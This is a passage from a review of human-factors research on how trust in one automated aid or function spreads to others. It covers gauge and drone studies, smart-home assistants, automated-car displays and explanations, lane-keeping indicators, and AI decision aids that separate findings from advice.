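| What the user has seen | Second aid, shared sensor | Second aid, own sensor |
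|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 94% |
| One error by the first aid | 72% | 94% |
| Then 5 correct outputs from the second aid | 92% | 98% |
| Then 5 more | 97% | 98% |

Even with a shared sensor, ten correct outputs from the second aid remove nearly all of the doubt. Distrusting an aid is therefore easiest to justify when the user has little direct experience of it. The people who imagined the flight had no record of how the landing gear or the flaps performed, and might reasonably have thought that an airline whose oxygen masks drop by mistake neglects its maintenance. People in the gauge experiments could watch the perfect aids work, so they had less reason to keep doubting them.

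An operator can also have good reason to refuse to use an aid they still trust. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a plant that is safe only if every subsystem works. If one subsystem becomes unreliable, the operator should stop using all of them, however good the others are.

Distrust can also spread between separate systems. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, in which more than 3,000 people read about mistakes in government welfare programs. An AI system's mistake lowered opinions of other AI systems more than a person's mistake lowered opinions of other people. Some of this could be sound inference, since two AI systems may well share methods or training data. But these participants had only read a short description, whereas Muir and Moray's operators had worked with the automation themselves, and their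 distrust did not spread to other systems.

### Attempts to keep trust separate

The most direct remedy is to tell people how good each aid is. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) tested this by giving participants information and feedback about the aids on a display of four gauges, where each aid was right 70% or 100% of the time. The information and feedback improved overall performance, but participants' rates of agreement with the aids still showed a largely system-wide pattern.

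Lopez and colleagues describe a similar result from Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, who gave participants feedback on the performance of every component. Participants no longer trusted all the components equally, but an unreliable one still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. Researchers usually count any such loss as system-wide trust, so the term covers both people who ignore the differences between aids and people who recognize most of them. Feedback can therefore make people much better at telling the aids apart, and the result may still be classed as system-wide trust.

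So far, making aids look different has not stopped distrust in one from spreading to the others. Lopez and colleagues also review a study by Kluck and colleagues in which people identified targets with four drones. The drones looked alike for half of the participants and differed in color, size and wing shape for the rest. Distrust spread in both groups. In the fighter pilot study, researchers gave some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities. This did not noticeably affect trust either, but there was little spread of distrust to prevent in that study.

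Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a simulated smart home app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. For half of the students, one assistant controlled every room, and for the others each room had an assistant with its own name and voice. The lights worked perfectly in all four rooms for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living room lights were right only 60% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

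| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms (average) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Living room automated | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Other rooms automated (average) | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room, whereas with one voice it fell for the living room and rose for the other three. Lopez and colleagues interpret the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because the living room's failures coincided with changes in trust in all four. They conclude that separate voices encourage component-specific trust.

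The results can also be read less favorably for the remedy. If trust were system-wide, trust in the working rooms should have fallen, but among the one-voice students it rose 19 points. These students also ended with a larger gap between their trust in good and bad rooms, 44 points compared with 18 for the four-voice students. The four-voice students gave automation that had never failed an average trust rating of only 42.

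A faulty room may have made the others look better by comparison, an effect that Lopez and colleagues note in earlier research. They also consider whether the one-voice students were learning how good the other rooms were, but prefer their own explanation because those rooms' reliability had not changed. A group whose four rooms all kept working for 60 trials would have shown how much trust rises with experience alone. The number of voices did not significantly affect how often students used the automation.

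### From parallel aids to analysis and decisions

The gauges, drones and rooms were parallel aids that did the same kind of job. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested something closer to a single system with several functions. 240 people used one simulated AI system for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. On each trial they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

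People's estimates of accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. Those whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. At that rate, someone who finished the grammar task expecting 40% accuracy would start travel planning with an estimate about 12 points lower than someone who finished the picture task expecting 80%.

Some of this link could come from some people's general optimism about AI, although the statistical model adjusted for stable differences between participants. When the model left out participants' earlier estimates, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, which suggests that experience did carry over.

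Biswas and colleagues count any carryover as a departure from rationality, reasoning that a rational user would start afresh with an unrelated task. This standard is strict when the same AI performs both tasks, because a system that is poor at grammar may have flaws that also affect its travel plans. A user who has not yet seen any travel plans therefore has some reason to expect less of them.

None of these tasks used the output of another, whereas in an aid with two functions the analysis feeds the decision. The air traffic aid from the earlier examples chooses correctly after 80% of right analyses and 10% of wrong ones. If *a* is the share of its analyses that are right, the share of its recommendations that are right is

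0.8*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.7*a*.

A controller who learns that the analysis is 10 points less reliable than it seemed should therefore expect the recommendations to be 7 points less reliable. Strictly component-specific trust would be a mistake here. But a bad choice after a correct analysis is no reason to trust the analysis less, as in the squad robot example.

The gauge experiments suggest that people may lower their trust in the recommendations by more than 7 points, since some people's distrust spreads even between independent aids. The experiments cannot show how much more. Muir and Moray's finding about two functions of one component is closer to the case of analysis and decisions, but distrust could have spread between those functions either because operators reasoned correctly about a shared fault or because of a halo effect.

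## Automated cars and AI decision aids that separate assessment from advice

The functions of an automated car run in sequence, unlike gauges and drones, which work side by side. The car detects the objects around it, predicts what they will do, and plans a path. In the four-function scheme, detection and prediction belong mostly to information analysis, and planning belongs to decision selection. Designers can display the result of each step on the windshield, so researchers can show people the results of one function and hide those of another.

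### Showing what a car sees, predicts and plans

Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, compared displays of the three steps. In an online study, 216 people in the United States watched a video of a drive through the busy center of Ulm, Germany, and imagined that they were sitting in an automated car. The researchers added graphics to the video:

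- The detection display colored pedestrians and cyclists red, other vehicles blue and signposts yellow.
- The prediction display put a circle above each pedestrian. Light blue meant that the car expected the person to stay on the sidewalk, dark blue that it expected them to cross, and yellow that it could not tell. Arrows showed where other vehicles would probably go, and their color showed how certain the car was.
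- The planning display used the same kind of arrows for the car's own path.

Every participant saw the same drive, with one of the eight possible combinations, including no display. Neural networks produced the detections and the pedestrian predictions, so viewers could see real mistakes, such as flickering colors. The researchers drew the vehicle paths by hand.

Participants rated their trust in the whole system from 1 to 5. Average trust was 3.11 among those who saw the planned path and 3.54 among those who did not, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The other two displays had no significant overall effect on trust.

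Participants also rated the car's abilities separately, on scales from 1 to 7. The prediction display had the broadest effect on these ratings. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Rated ability | Predictions hidden | Predictions shown | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing pedestrians | 5.65 | 4.51 | 0.7 |
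| Recognizing vehicles | 5.73 | 5.02 | 0.5 |
| Steering | 5.99 | 5.64 | 0.3 |

People who saw the predictions also rated the car's ability to predict lower. Seeing the planned path lowered these ratings too, but did not significantly change ratings of the car's steering, speed control or driving style. So displaying the car's decisions affected opinions of its analysis more clearly than opinions of its driving.

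Colley and colleagues suggest that the wrong predictions caused a halo effect. Some of the effect could reflect sound reasoning, since viewers may have taken a missing circle as a sign that the car had not detected a pedestrian. But the detection display would have shown missed pedestrians more directly, and it did not significantly lower the same ratings. The prediction display also made the windshield look more cluttered and required more mental effort, which may have annoyed people.

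Colley and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of overtrust, because people often rated the car's abilities higher when they saw less of its workings. The wording of the ratings supports this interpretation. Participants rated their agreement that the car "recognizes all pedestrians" perfectly in every situation, a statement that a single missed pedestrian makes false. Their average rating was 5.65 out of 7 without the predictions and still above the midpoint with them. The researchers did not compare the ratings with a count of the networks' errors, so it is unknown how far people overestimated the car.

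### When the car fails without warning

The drive in the video went smoothly. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested similar displays when the car made dangerous mistakes. In a driving simulator, 48 participants supervised a car that steered and braked by itself. One group of 12 had no display, another saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw the planned path, and the last saw both.

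Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and no alarm sounded. Drivers who were shown the detected objects could notice that the hazard had no box around it, and drivers who were shown the planned path could notice that it ran into the hazard. After each event, the drivers rated their situation awareness and their trust in the car as a whole.

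Drivers who saw only the detected objects reported more awareness than drivers with no display (by 0.61 points, where the overall average was 5.2), but did not trust the car significantly more. Drivers who saw only the planned path trusted the car 15.5 points more than those with no display (ratings ranged from 0 to 91). Drivers who saw both trusted it most, 20.8 points more than those with no display, but reported less awareness than those who saw only the detected objects.

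Drivers gave every trust rating after a hazard that the car had mishandled, and all four groups faced the same hazards, so the extra trust did not come from the car performing better. It could still be reasonable if the planned path made the car's mistakes easier to catch, which might also explain the rise in trust in the mission planning experiment. But drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events, and the displays did not significantly change that rate. Wang and colleagues' statistical model suggests that the displays help drivers take over by making them more aware of the situation, and the planned path alone did not significantly raise awareness.

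Showing the planned path lowered trust in the online study and raised it in the simulator. The arrows in the online study also showed how uncertain the car was, whereas the simulator's plain green line did not. The people in the simulator were responsible for the car, so knowing its planned path was more useful to them. Chance may also have contributed to the difference, since with 12 drivers per group, the plausible range for the 15.5-point effect is about 2 to 29 points.

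Wang and colleagues varied what drivers could see of a failure, but not which function failed. A further experiment could give every driver both displays. In some events, the car would draw a box around a pedestrian but still plan a path through them, a planning failure. In others, it would plan the same path without drawing a box, a detection failure. Both kinds of event would be equally dangerous. If drivers then trusted planning less after the first kind and detection less after the second, they would be attributing each failure to the right function.

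### Wrong explanations, good driving

Two experiments kept the car's driving good and changed only the accuracy of what it told passengers. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), 232 people watched simulated drives, each with three different explanations. The car always drove safely and legally. When it braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate version was that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. In the second version, the car gave the right action but the wrong reason, that a cyclist was crossing. In the third, it gave the wrong action and the wrong reason, that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

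| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The version with the wrong reason is close to a case the squad robot experiment lacked, where a machine misreads a situation but still does the right thing. People think less of the machine's actions in that case, even when nothing bad happens. Kaufman and colleagues found this surprising because the driving was identical.

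As with aids that may share a sensor, whether this reaction was reasonable depends on whether the software that made the mistake also helps drive the car, which the passengers could not tell. They did seem to consider the errors' possible consequences. Explanations that gave a wrong action lowered confidence in the car's driving by a further 0.45 points if following them would have caused an accident.

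Each participant also saw the same drive with all three explanations, in a random order. This makes the comparison precise, but because only the explanation changed, participants may have felt that their ratings should change too. Someone who rides in one car every day would have much more driving to judge and fewer reasons to compare explanations.

In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) varied how often an automated car's announcements were wrong. In a virtual reality simulator, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the car used specific names for what it detected and made one mistake in 22 announcements, calling a car a van. On another, it made 12 mistakes in 24, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. On the third, it used vague words like "vehicle" and "road user," which would hide such mistakes. None of the mistakes affected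 the driving.

| Average rating (1–7) | Vague | Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when half of the detailed announcements were wrong than when only one was, but their wish to take over did not differ significantly between the two rides. Omeiza and colleagues write in their abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the averages for the vague ride and the ride with one wrong announcement were nearly the same, and the difference was not significant.

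Of the car experiments described here, this one comes closest to varying the reliability of the analysis while holding the decisions fixed. Passengers clearly reacted to the difference between about 95% and 50% accuracy, but this is little evidence that they would notice a drop from 95% to 85%. They answered questions about safety, anxiety and taking over only for the ride as a whole. Trust came up only in written comments, where six people expressed distrust after the 50% ride and none did after the 95% ride. One passenger wrote that the errors "made me trust its judgement less." Another noticed false explanations but still felt safe. This second passenger may have judged the car's perception separately from its driving, but only separate ratings of the two could show how common that is.

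### A display can be wrong about the analysis

Experimenters introduce the car's mistakes in a simulator and so know when they occur, but the driver of a real car has only the display to go by, which may not match what the car has detected. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined the dashboard symbol that shows whether a lane keeping system has detected the lane markings. Their paper, *Silence Is Not Assurance*, analyzed about 11 hours of difficult driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers.

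The researchers could not inspect these proprietary systems, and no agreed standard defines when a marking is visible enough. They therefore compared the symbol with two other signals, the confidence of a separate camera system watching the same road and the driver's force on the steering wheel. They used a statistical model to estimate, from the pattern of agreement among the three signals, how often the lane was really hard to see and how often each signal was right. The model assumes that the signals err independently.

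The model estimated that the markings were hard to see 13% of the time. The symbol showed "not detected" for only 47% of those seconds overall, 79% for the one Honda model and about 45% for the Toyota and Hyundai models. In half of the periods when the separate camera had low confidence for at least two seconds, the symbol never changed. When the symbol failed to change during such a period and the driver was not actively steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both the symbol and the camera indicated that the lane was visible.

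The markings were easy enough to see 87% of the time overall, 92% of the time when the symbol read "detected," and 70% of the time when it read "not detected." A driver who assumed that the markings were visible would therefore have been right only a little more often when the symbol read "detected" than overall. These percentages apply to difficult roads and would differ in ordinary driving.

A driver whose trust in the lane detection rose and fell exactly with the symbol would still be poorly calibrated, because a display of a system's analysis doesn't measure how reliable that analysis is.

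### Evidence alone, or evidence with advice

AI decision aids allow a cleaner separation because a designer can leave out the advice. A program that reads chest X-rays can mark a suspicious area and estimate the probability of disease, leaving the physician to decide what to do. It can also add a recommendation, such as a referral for a biopsy. Researchers can show physicians the same X-rays and findings with or without the recommendation, so that only the advice differs.

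Suppose three groups of physicians in an experiment all see the program's findings, which are right 80% of the time. One group sees only the findings. The other two also get recommendations, which are right 80% of the time for one group and 60% of the time for the other. The physicians learn the correct answers as they go, and at the end they estimate how often the findings and the recommendations were right. The table shows what two hypothetical kinds of physician would answer.

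| | Findings only | With good advice | With poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each function on its record | 80% | 80% and 80% | 80% and 60% |
| Forms one overall impression | 80% | 80% and 80% | 70% and 70% |

Researchers can tell the two kinds of physician apart only in the group that gets poor advice. Even there, a question about trust in the program as a whole would not distinguish them, because both might reasonably give it a 70. The group that sees only findings lets researchers check whether the mere presence of advice changes trust in the analysis. It does if physicians who get good advice rate the findings higher or lower than this group does.

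In this design, the findings are wrong on the same X-rays in every group, so the researchers can also compare errors fairly by looking at the physicians' final decisions on those X-rays. They cannot compare acceptance rates across all three groups, because physicians without advice have no wrong recommendation to accept.

Advice may also make people pay less attention to the evidence. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, cites an experiment in which people often followed an AI system's advice even when it contradicted other information or their own judgment. Physicians who go straight to the recommendation would learn little about how reliable the findings are, so their trust in the findings would have little to do with that reliability. Explanations do not necessarily solve this. In research that Rehman reviews, they help mainly when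 people can use them to check whether an answer is right, and they can make people more confident in AI output without making their judgments more accurate.

### Asking people whether their own trust is well matched

Counting a system's errors takes work, so some researchers ask users to rate their own calibration instead. Rehman surveyed 342 people in South Korea, most of them under 31, about an AI system they chose. They rated how good its explanations were, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted and relied on it. They also rated their own calibration, with statements such as "I rely on the system appropriately."

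People who trusted their system more also thought their trust was better calibrated (a correlation of 0.63), and those who thought so relied on the system more (0.60). Rehman did not measure how well any of the systems performed, and says the results describe perceived rather than actual calibration.

People's ratings of how well their trust matches a system's performance can differ from how well it actually does. For example, one person uses a chatbot that answers their questions correctly 90% of the time, and another uses one that is right 60% of the time. Both expect 90% accuracy and strongly agree that their trust matches the system's performance. The survey would give them the same calibration score, although the second person overestimates the chatbot's accuracy by 30 percentage points. That person can't report an error they don't know about, and anyone who knew would probably have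 lowered their expectations already.

The correlation with trust is a reason to doubt that the ratings reflect actual calibration. If a chatbot is right 60% of the time, raising a user's expectation from 40% to 60% improves calibration, but raising it from 60% to 80% worsens it. More trust could go with better calibration across the sample only if most people trusted their systems too little. A simpler explanation, which Rehman also considers, is that people who trust a system feel confident about that trust, even when it is excessive. Nobody can check this by testing the systems, because the survey did not record which ones people had chosen. It also asked about each system as a whole, so people could not report trusting a chatbot's summaries but not its advice.

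In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) defend a less strict approach. They argue that assessing the balance between trust and a system's capabilities reveals more about how, why and when people use automation than measuring that balance objectively. They describe a driver who gets ready to take over because they expect a takeover request, which may be a sign of good calibration, and a person who distrusts a car that drives safely, which is a sign of poor calibration. Both judgments roughly compare trust with the car's performance, so whoever makes them has to know what the car can do. A survey of users' opinions about themselves does not include such a comparison.

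Walker and colleagues also give a reason why users may misjudge their own calibration. They argue that experience with a car depends on the range of situations a driver has met, not on the distance driven. In one study they describe, 15 people read the manual for an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and then drove with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and was stable by the fifth. Limitations that the drivers had read about but never met on the road disappeared from their understanding of the system. Such drivers could sincerely say that their trust matched the system's reliability, and this might be true on their usual route.
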